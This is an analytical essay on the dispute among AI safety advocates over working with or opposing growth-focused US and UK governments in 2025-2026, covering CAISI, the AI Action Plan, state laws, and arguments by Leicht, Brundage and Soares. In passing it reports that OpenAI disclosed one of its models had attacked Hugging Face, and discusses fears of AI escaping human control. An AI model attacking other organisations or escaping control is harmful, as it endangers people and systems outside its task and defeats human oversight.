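# Working with or against opportunity-first governments: the dispute among AI safety advocates since 2025

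## The policy turn of 2025 and the choice it forced

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that want governments and companies to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Their fears range from a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen to AI systems escaping human control and, in the worst case, killing everyone. In 2023 and 2024 the American and British governments took up part of their agenda. But in 2025 both governments became opportunity-first, to different degrees. They treated AI mainly as a source of growth and national power, and new safety rules mainly as an obstacle to these. Advocates had to decide whether to keep advising officials who rejected much of what they believed, or to pressure those officials from outside through voters, the media, protest and the courts. They disagreed, and many ended up doing both.

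### The gains of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments there agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Both China and the United States joined it, which Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) still counted as a rare British advantage. That month the British government also set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models for dangerous abilities. It was the world's first with public backing, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The Biden administration created a counterpart in the US Department of Commerce. The US institute defined the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*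 (2025).

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was more demanding. It instructed AI companies to test new models for safety and to share the results with the government before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Advocates won most of this by expert briefing. Researchers, think-tank staff and people from the AI companies explained the danger to ministers, civil servants and presidential aides, who could act without a vote in any legislature. Public campaigning consisted largely of open letters, such as the Future of Life Institute's call in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Those letters carried weight more because eminent people had signed them than because a movement supported them. It is hard to establish how much the briefing influenced policy. The policy researcher Jason Hausenloy (2025)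 writes only that the Biden administration was influenced by the lobbying of effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI safety work. ChatGPT's sudden success was also pushing officials the same way. The method more clearly left the gains exposed, because neither Congress nor Parliament had written them into law and they would last only as long as the people in office wanted them.

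### January to July 2025

Britain moved first, and more gently. On 13 January, the UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had commissioned from Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit. Clifford called for expanding public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI Growth Zones" with quicker planning approval for data centres. He urged ministers to "be on the side of innovators" and judged investing too little to be much riskier than investing too much. He also listed the AI Safety Institute among the country's strengths, and wanted British AI champions partly for influence over the "values, safety and governance" of future AI. David Lynch (2025), in *AI action plan*, reported that Keir Starmer, the prime minister, would take forward all 50 recommendations.

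The American reversal began a week later, on 20 January, when President Trump revoked 78 of his predecessor's actions on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's AI order among them. Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told three senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed this policy, and asked for an action plan within 180 days.

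On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit. He said that the earlier summit had been named for AI safety, but that he would talk about "AI opportunity" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* took this line as typical of the new mood. Wesley Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) noted that Vance did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", a caveat that other accounts tended to omit.

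Vance's claim that restrictions would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead was more awkward for advocates. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was blunter. Platformer quotes him on a "doomer industrial complex" that was using fear to capture regulators. An official who believes this has a reason to discount an expert briefing because of who gives it, regardless of its content.

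Three days after Vance spoke, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". The institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The same announcement included an agreement with the AI company Anthropic to cooperate on using AI in public services. In a statement that the UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that none of the hoped-for growth was possible unless the country could mitigate AI's risks.

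The German Marshall Fund reports that in March the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from the institute's own name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but the tasks he listed for CAISI were milder. Its staff would seek voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They would also assess foreign models, act as industry's main contact in the federal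 government, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation abroad.

Both institutes thus kept tests that are important to people who worry about catastrophe. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie called the American change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description fits the weapons and cyber testing better than the other duties, since defending companies from foreign regulators is a strange job for a safety body. When they announced the changes, neither Kyle nor Lutnick mentioned the danger that many advocates fear most, which is that AI systems might escape human control.

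The plan that Trump had ordered in January, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out on 23 July. Cristiano Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, saw it as a deeper split with Biden's focus on safety. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a recap by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows why. The White House wanted a government-wide effort to find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and it wanted agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. But the plan also had a section on "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", which gave the Pentagon's research agency the job of funding breakthroughs in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, and any institution with federal research funding would have to order synthetic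 DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, welcomed the parts on interpretability, evaluations and CAISI.

The turn was real but uneven. The White House also had second thoughts in 2026, but advocates who chose a strategy in 2025 could not count on that.

### Federal laws, executive orders and state laws

Much of what advocates later fought over depends on who can make binding rules in the United States. A federal law, or statute, needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house if he vetoes it. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so statutes are hard to pass. Once in force, a statute binds companies and states until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

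An executive order is the president's instruction to the agencies under him. He can use only the powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives him, so Biden had to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, as the basis for his demands on AI companies. Under the standard terms at the end of Trump's order of 23 January 2025, agencies must carry it out lawfully and within available funds, and nobody gains a right to enforce it in court. The next president can cancel an executive order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's.

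A company that does business in a state must obey that state's laws, so a single large state can set terms for a whole industry. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The German Marshall Fund calls New York's RAISE Act almost identical.

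Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Preemption is when federal law displaces state law on the same matter, and Congress can choose how much to displace. Under floor preemption, a federal minimum displaces weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in force. A broader clause can displace strong state laws too, even without replacing them with a federal safety rule.

In December 2025, after Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, Trump tried to move toward preempting such laws himself with the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The German Marshall Fund notes that many legal experts expect court challenges because the Constitution gives only Congress the authority to preempt. However, a regulation can also displace state law if Congress has given the agency the power to issue it, and the litigation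 task force that Trump set up may argue in court that existing regulations already do so. A president can also put pressure on states through federal funding. TIME reported that the Action Plan threatened to limit AI-related federal funding for states whose rules the administration finds too burdensome.

Although the White House was unreceptive, American advocates could still win state laws in California or New York. But Congress could override those laws with a single clause, and the people best placed to soften that clause would be those its drafters were still willing to consult. British advocates had fewer alternatives. A government with a majority in the House of Commons largely decides what becomes law, so they had to persuade ministers, or persuade enough members of Parliament and voters to put pressure on ministers.

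### Accommodation, opposition and the main groups

Accommodation means seeking influence by working with an opportunity-first government, using its vocabulary and pursuing goals it already accepts. The German Marshall Fund, for example, advises Europeans who want American cooperation to present their work as a matter of catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, and to avoid the label "AI safety". This approach had potential allies around Trump. Hausenloy mapped the factions there in April 2025 and found technology investors who wanted no restraints on AI, but also national security hawks, some of whom would want rigorous testing of AI systems, and a populist right that distrusted Silicon Valley.

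Opposition means trying to influence the government or the companies by making their course more damaging to them politically, legally or reputationally. Its methods include campaigns, lawsuits, protests and election spending. Some opponents want a pause, which would halt frontier development for a time or until developers meet certain conditions. Others want a legal prohibition on building superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

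Eight groups come up again and again in the dispute:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies Congress and the executive branch in Washington for AI safeguards.
- Encode began as a youth movement and now promotes AI bills, above all in the states.
- The Alliance for Secure AI, which the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser leads, warns the press and the public about advanced AI and pays special attention to conservatives.
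- The Future of Life Institute, under the physicist Max Tegmark, funds research and campaigns against uncontrolled AI development.
- ControlAI, a campaign group with its roots in London, asks legislators to support a prohibition on superintelligence.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, made its name with the mathematical safety research that Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes; it has since turned to persuading the public and policymakers that nobody should build superintelligence.
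- PauseAI, a volunteer movement that started in the Netherlands in 2023, holds lawful protests and lobbies for a pause.
- Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, blockades AI companies' offices and accepts arrest as part of the method.

The groups on this list do not divide cleanly into two camps. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, the response to the Action Plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised the plan's interpretability research, evaluations and biological-threat testing, but attacked its funding threat to states as a "dangerous precedent". Encode negotiates over the text of bills and has also filed a court brief against OpenAI's restructuring. The Future of Life Institute sent the White House recommendations for the Action Plan two years after calling for a pause. ControlAI's staff use an insider's method, private meetings with legislators,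 to ask for something that neither government wants. It therefore helps to consider both whom each group talks to and what it asks for.

### The three questions

One disagreement was about the value of access, which means having officials consult you before they decide. An adviser who favoured accommodation could point to the Action Plan, which CSET found took up many recommendations from the more than 10,000 responses to the government's request for ideas, including continued interpretability research. A sceptic could answer that the administration had its own military reasons to want models it could understand, and that the plan left CAISI without power to stop a release. Both points are true, but neither shows what the plan would have contained if safety advocates had stayed away.

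Advocates also disagreed over what keeps an adviser credible. An adviser who talks to an official about bioweapons and Chinese competition but keeps quiet about extinction may keep the appointment, then lose the official's trust when the fuller view comes out. But telling officials the full risk, and the remedy the adviser thinks it calls for, may confirm what Sacks had said about doomers. Even praise can put credibility at risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation likened the plan's evaluations to Food and Drug Administration approvals, which was generous because that agency can keep a drug off the market, while CAISI works through agreements that companies may decline.

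The bitterest arguments were about when cooperation becomes complicity, meaning shared responsibility for a harm through helping, staffing or lending credibility to those who cause it. A scientist who joins CAISI may catch a model that would help someone make a chemical weapon. But CAISI also has orders to resist foreign regulation of the companies whose models it tests, and having a safety expert on its staff makes those companies look better supervised than the law requires them to be. Advocates who agreed on all the facts about such a job still disagreed about whether a decent person should take it.

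## How advisers gain access to a government that rejects their premise

Officials who see AI safety mainly as a drag on growth still need people who understand the technology, and they employ few of them. Advisers who accommodate these officials gain access by helping to fill that shortage. They supply knowledge or labour that officials want for their own reasons, and in return they can comment while a decision is still open. They do not have to convince anyone that AI could kill everyone. But officials can end the arrangement whenever they like, and in 2026 they ended it with a new director of CAISI after four days.

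### Four ways in

Advisers gain access most directly by working in government. In a typical fellowship, a nonprofit pays a specialist to spend a year or two in a congressional office or an agency. The office gains an expert it could not otherwise afford, and the specialist writes memos for policymakers. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the shortage of experts to a House committee in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said that people able to test AI models could easily earn more in industry, and that he wanted CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty".

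Critics already had a case against advisers taking government posts. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, held senior posts in Biden's White House between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that he used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. He and those staff also had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic. An expert can probably achieve more inside government than as an outside adviser, but opponents can later describe the appointment as a conflict of interest, as some did here.

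Advisers who do not want a government post can offer technical help. CAISI's scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Outside researchers can contribute test questions and methods to this work, or check its results. CAISI has good reason to accept this help because it received only $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

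Advisers can also give officials text that can go into a draft with little rewriting. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that is not a safety group, is a good example. Its recommendations name the Biden order to replace, the clean-energy conditions to strike from it and the legal powers to invoke. In 2026, during an argument over whether governments should slow AI progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues offered a similar list in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The term "low-regret" is useful because it implies that officials need not settle the argument before acting.

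Private briefings are the least documented form of access. An official can ask basic questions without embarrassment, and the adviser learns which objections matter and which are for show. If the briefing goes well, the adviser may see the next draft early, get a definition or threshold changed, and receive a call the next time the subject comes up. The official doesn't commit to any of this, and the adviser usually does the work first in the hope of gaining influence later.

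### Where the exchange breaks down

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, seemed useful to both sides when the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, citing the Washington Post, adds that this happened after the White House realised he had worked there. The department said it selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Neither account gives Burns's competence as a reason. The people who know frontier models best have mostly worked for the companies that build them, so a government can reject an adviser because of the same experience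 that makes him useful.

Anthropic also ran into trouble two months later, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that led the company to take two models offline. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said that Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages", though this is one side's account. The White House also had a concrete complaint, that Anthropic had given an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to its Mythos model. Still, Anthropic is a large company that could easily get meetings, and these had not been enough to prevent the conflict.

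Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned after three months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people expected the move to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, while others feared that the White House would mute its findings. Unpublished research is a particular problem for anyone who gives such a body technical help in the hope of influence, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on results they cannot read.

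### Leicht's case against the 2023 method

In February 2025, days after Vance's speech in Paris, Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI politics, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that expert briefing no longer worked. He attributed its earlier successes to shaping politicians' first encounters with AI. His main example is Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit after repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. In 2023 politicians knew that they did not understand AI, and the few experts who could explain it could add their own cautious recommendations.

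Politicians now knew more about AI, though less than they thought, so they had less use for a neutral explainer. Leicht notes that briefing someone who wrongly believes himself an expert is much more frustrating. The experts were also no longer neutral. Many had taken a public position on SB-1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and an aide could find their side with one search. An adviser could still present safety to a Republican as national security, but the Republican would remember that the Democrats had wanted much the same thing a year earlier.

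Advocates now needed leverage, a reason for a politician to put their issue ahead of others. Leicht looked for three kinds of leverage and found none.

Leicht's first point was that voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not rank AI safety among their most important issues. Opponents could draw support from causes voters did care about, such as growth, cutting bureaucracy and staying ahead of China. Leicht blamed this partly on an early decision by effective altruists to build an elite movement with little to offer the general public.

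AI safety also had no place in either party's platform, so its advocates could not count on an election win to give it a chance. It was close enough to the Democrats for Republicans to retaliate against it, but few Democrats protested when Vance rejected it, and Leicht saw little hope that they would make it a priority in 2026 or 2028.

That left what American commentators call the "Secret Congress", the bills that both parties pass quietly because few voters are watching. Such bills can't have large economic or political drawbacks, or one side will fight over them publicly. Leicht thought many safety demands would require a lot of money and slow growth, and that their political drawbacks were even greater because they conflicted with deregulation and seemed to risk losing to China.

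His account of cheap bills has held up fairly well. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Obernolte believed CAISI needed closer to $100 million and offered an amendment for that sum. The committee's senior Democrat would have supported it, but Obernolte withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need. The modest testing bill united the committee even though Congress was otherwise split on AI. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* surveyed members' views in 2026 and found that they largely followed party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly preferring a hands-off approach.

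Leicht added that events might not bring the movement the support it lacks. Other causes gain support as harms accumulate, but AI could go well until its first large accident, which might be the catastrophe the movement wants to prevent.

Leicht ended by warning advocates against renaming the cause without changing the agenda. Officials will notice if an advocate for AI safety comes back as an advocate for AI security and asks for the same limits. He wanted advocates to decide what they would give up, and noticed that they talked much more about how to signal a shift than about what the shift should be. In a sequel, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, he proposed that different groups make different bets. A few could become openly Republican, which would earn them places on party call sheets that bipartisan groups never get, and other groups could disown them if the bet failed.

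He also warned against "poisoned" wins, which the movement might pursue by getting as much as possible from surviving safety agreements and institutions, backing state AI bills, or joining short-lived coalitions, for instance with environmentalists against data centres. Each might bring a victory to show funders, but opponents would then blame the safety movement for every badly written clause and every start-up that closed, making the next federal fight harder. He even suggested that the movement might distance itself from such laws.

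This is the weakest part of the essay. It treats the reputational damage from backing state laws as large and the laws' benefit as close to nothing. An advocate who followed it strictly would have stayed out of the campaigns for California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which bind frontier developers and gave Congress something to bargain over. Leicht himself later called the California legislation fairly uncontroversial. His broader point, that a lost reputation is hard to recover, is more persuasive, and the dismissal of Burns is consistent with it.

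By October 2025, in *The Devil You Know*, Leicht was proposing a truce with the "tech right", the technologists and investors around David Sacks in the White House. He argued that their power came from expertise and business ties rather than from voters, so it would shrink as the public paid more attention to AI. They attacked safety advocates partly because doing so carried little political risk. No Republican senator belonged to the safety camp, whereas an attack on people who worried about jobs or children would have started a fight inside the party.

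Leicht therefore expected advocates to have chances soon to hurt the tech right, and he urged them to hold back. He argued that its likely successors were populists who understood the technology less well. The tech right had at least produced an Action Plan that delivered on some safety topics, and its quarrel with populists in Congress let outsiders play one group off against the other. He accepted that the truce had to be mutual, since he could hardly ask people under attack for restraint.

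Events did not follow either path. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) reported that Sacks was stepping back and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Influence was passing to a wider group of officials that included Lutnick, whose controls on Anthropic amounted to a licensing regime. These officials were not the populists Leicht had feared. In a footnote, he had allowed for a security scare that would move AI policy to the National Security Council and the Pentagon. That comes closer to what happened, although Lutnick runs the Commerce Department.

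### Deriving safety from Trump's own goals

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, tried accommodation before the new government took office. In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, he started from what Trump and Vance had said themselves, rather than what their advisers had said, and asked what else they would need to get what they wanted. Trump wanted American leadership in AI and had spoken of serious dangers from it. He would probably repeal or amend Biden's order, and he was wary of new wars. Vance had indicated support for open-source AI.

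Some of these aims conflict. Companies in a race cut corners, and they do not bear the full cost if a model causes billions of dollars in damage, so unrestricted competition could produce the very accidents that Trump had called scary. Open-source models help American firms, but they also hand their abilities to China. Brundage offered several ways to ease the conflicts:

- Congress could pass a federal safety law that preempted the patchwork of state laws and clarified who is liable for harm.
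- The government could hire AI experts faster and pay them more. The US AI Safety Institute then had only about ten research scientists.
- It could speed up safety research with prizes and purchase guarantees, as Trump's first administration had done for vaccines under Operation Warp Speed.
- It could try narrower export controls, for example by selling chips to authoritarian countries if the chips carried location trackers and China agreed to verification.

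Every item gives Republicans their own reason to agree. Brundage was also open about his premise, writing that the worst case was extinction. But an official who accepts that two goals conflict can still choose between them, and the adviser has no say in that choice. In December 2025 Trump pursued preemption by executive order, although Congress had not passed the federal safety law that Brundage's proposal paired with preemption.

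Brundage and Werner (2025) argued for an AI agreement with China in a second essay, *America First Meets Safety First*, published that April. Export controls had slowed China but could not stop it, they wrote, because it had the engineers and would eventually get the computing power. America would have to live with powerful Chinese AI, and both countries had an interest in preventing disasters. Trump liked bilateral deals and wanted to be remembered as a peacemaker. He had also spoken of AI as "the rabbit that gets away", which they took as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control. They suggested that each country verify the other's promises by tracking the use of computing power.

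A month later, in *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht used almost the same argument as an example of what not to do, though he did not mention the essay. He thought it shallow to justify a bargain by saying that Trump is a dealmaker, and his list of policies that did not naturally fit the administration included less adversarial treaties with China. He did not object to using a fit that was real, as with Chinese competition or government efficiency.

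He also saw a danger in succeeding with the vocabulary alone. AI policy groups had spent months saying that America must win the AI race. The administration then used the same language to justify scrapping Biden's limits on chip exports and allowing large sales to the Middle East, which most of those groups opposed. Advisers who win attention by talking about China may regret what officials do with it. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls the race dynamics between the two countries "pretty terrible" in a scenario where the American government is strongly committed to racing China and devotes significant national resources to it.

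### Republican staff in Congress

Congressional staff seemed more open than the White House. One advocate, whose group had drafted AI legislation and taken it around congressional offices, found that even in 2025 Republican staffers were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. They were waiting for the administration's official position, due that July in the Action Plan. The advocate attributed their party's opposition mostly to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. By this account, safety groups had helped cause the opposition by backing an executive order that only one party supported, and should have insisted on bills with sponsors from both. Another advocate replied that Congress had not looked likely to act soon, and that the order had at least made safety testing normal for governments to ask about.

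These reports deserve some weight because the people making them were in the meetings. But staffers are usually polite to visitors, and those waiting for the party line will probably follow it. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* found that the race with China had become the dominant concern about AI on Capitol Hill. The safest reading is that many Republican offices would support a modest safety measure once their leaders allowed it, but few would go first.

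### The British inside track

British advisers dealt with a government that had already accepted much of their premise. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but ministers delayed the bill once in office. Being associated with one party hurt American advocates but mattered much less in Britain, because a Conservative prime minister had founded the AI Safety Institute and a Labour government kept it.

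An adviser in London could therefore remind ministers of their own promise, whereas Brundage had to piece one together from Trump's remarks. But a delay is awkward to fight, because ministers can keep consulting without refusing anything, and an adviser who complains in public may lose a place in a consultation that could still produce a law. ControlAI chose to build support among parliamentarians instead.

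After the Paris summit, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set out three options for advocates who work with governments. They can try to raise political interest in safety, prepare laws for a moment when an accident or a startling new AI ability raises it, or treat the current level of interest as fixed. For the third option, she recommends in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* policies that reduce AI risk and "genuinely" serve another of the government's aims, and she warns against promoting safety under false pretences. A minister who wants growth might fund AI for vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. Any government would want to be ready for AI-driven cyber-attacks on its infrastructure.

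Britain has gone furthest on her other example, a government's ability to monitor AI. The American centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press, so a researcher who wants to do this work inside government has far more to join in London. Vocabulary constrained advisers in Britain too. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) pointed out that the G7, to which Britain belongs, never used the word "safety" in its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity. Whittlestone's approach suits such a government, but none of her examples would oblige companies to do anything, as the law Labour had promised was meant to.

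### What insiders can claim

Officials rarely name the adviser who changed a decision, and records rarely link an adviser's draft to the final text, so good evidence of influence is scarce. One of the better-documented cases, Matheny's hiring, came to light through the Freedom of Information Act and concerns the Biden years. Insiders can still plausibly claim influence over at least five measures.

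- The British AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit are the best case. Leicht's account gives both a mechanism, in Sunak's repeated meetings with advocates, and the right order of events. But Sunak was receptive, so this is evidence about briefing before the policy turn.
- The American institute survived. Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri, three scholars at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in 2025 of reports that the administration might eliminate it, and it carried on as CAISI with its weapons and cyber testing. The evidence that safety advisers saved it is weak. Companies had their own uses for a single point of contact in the government, and OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.
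- The Action Plan included interpretability research and model evaluations. The overlap that CSET found with public submissions counts for something, but with so many submissions almost any plan would have matched some of them. The evidence here is weak to moderate.
- The bill to write CAISI into law had support from both parties, and Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources. The committee voted a month before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain the vote, though it probably helped at the July hearing. There is decent evidence that advisers were asking for something both parties could accept, and little about who persuaded whom. In November the centre's budget was still $10 million.
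- The United States and China agreed to talk about AI. At a summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, as Saunders, in *The Backlash That Hasn't Arrived...Yet*, records. Brundage and Werner had proposed something similar, but the resemblance is the only link, which makes this the weakest claim of the five. Bessent's stated aim was to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", while Brundage and Werner also wanted the two governments to guard against losing control of their own.

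## Whether advisers should say all they believe

An adviser who tells an official that AI could kill everyone, or that companies should stop building more powerful models, may not get a second meeting. Advisers who leave this out may keep meeting the official for years without ever making the point they think is most important. Only advisers whose views would alarm the official face this problem. Someone who worries mainly about AI-assisted bioterrorism can say everything they believe and still sound moderate.

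Both camps want influence, so they argue mostly about how officials react to blunt warnings.

### Soares's case for candor

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* in 2025, shortly before the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. People had often told him that he was avoiding an unpleasant trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. He replied that candor is usually the more effective choice as well. Pressed by readers to say exactly what he was claiming, he broke the argument into numbered premises in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. In substance they are:

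- Advocates often worry about one thing, such as the race to superintelligence, and talk to officials about another, such as bioweapons, because they expect it to go down better.
- Officials are often just as willing to hear about the real worry.
- A bad reaction to an embarrassed advocate proves little, because listeners pick up the embarrassment.
- Time spent on the substitute is time lost for the main point.
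- The substitute confuses officials who are trying to understand the situation.
- It can make enemies of people who would agree about the great danger but dislike the small rules.
- Listeners sense that the advocate is holding something back.
- Advocates mistake their own discomfort at defying the consensus for evidence that defying it would go badly.

Most of the argument depends on officials being willing to listen. If they are not, the time spent discussing bioweapons is not lost, because there would otherwise have been no meeting.

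Soares's main example of caution doing harm is SB-1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to shape the bill around that threat. By his description, the bill instead more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. A friend who helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson from politicians such as Vance and Senator Ted Cruz, who spoke of AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. He thought they had missed the threat of extinction because the bill barely raised it. People who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for a yearly report, he argued, so a listener could reasonably suspect another motive. Soares accepts that the veto fits his friend's view as well as his own.

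Candor as Soares describes it need not be abrasive. An adviser can tell a senator what they believe, add that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offer to work together where their interests overlap. Such an adviser could still help with a modest testing bill. An adviser can also be candid without being as pessimistic as Soares. One commenter who does not believe that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone still agreed that people should state without embarrassment whatever concern they have.

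Other advocates put the silence down to social pressure. Holly Elmore (2025), who leads PauseAI US, accused effective altruists of a "courage problem" in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* and said they feared losing legitimacy if they opposed the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied that he had struggled with this himself, especially while he was there. Esben Kran, a technical researcher, wrote that the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. He added that nobody will listen to people at the top if they expressed no opinions on their way there. This was his own impression, and he invited insiders to contradict him.

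A blunt warning may be useful even if the official rejects it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (November 2026) that politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. If so, a blunt warning would give an official a reason to act that a softened briefing would not. But this works best if the warning is on record, and most of what advisers tell officials is private.

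### The case for restraint

Soon after Biden's executive order, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that advisers have limited political capital, the goodwill they can use on requests that officials would rather refuse. A commenter quoted his remarks in reply to Elmore. Shulman would put an early pause far down his list of requests because it would take a lot of political capital for the benefit. He preferred measures that made sense from several points of view, such as reporting rules for powerful new models and government power to limit dangerous corner-cutting by racing companies. He also thought a pause would do more good later, and that a voluntary one now might use up the chance for it. Elmore said that Shulman had since told her he meant unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not ask for. In the quoted remarks, he said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great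 powers.

Shulman's point is about what advisers should request and doesn't settle what they should disclose. An adviser could tell a minister that AI might cause human extinction and then ask only for reporting rules. In practice, the two may be hard to separate, because a minister who hears "extinction" will wonder what the adviser will request next.

Blunt warnings can also hurt colleagues who did not make them. In Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026), a conservative columnist listed what he considered wrong forecasts by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He compared Amodei's warnings to a showman's self-promotion and used them to argue against any AI regulation. An adviser who has never worked for an AI company may then have to answer for Amodei's forecasts.

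Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, expected more of this. In November 2026 a report on how fast AI was accelerating its own development led several well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward, and Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now had an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz warned that if 2027 passed without an upheaval, opponents would say that everyone who had thought one possible was discredited. He argued that forecasters who give an event a probability should lose only some credibility if it does not happen. That standard is fair, but hostile columnists are unlikely to apply it. A candid adviser can reduce this risk by describing the danger without putting a year on it.

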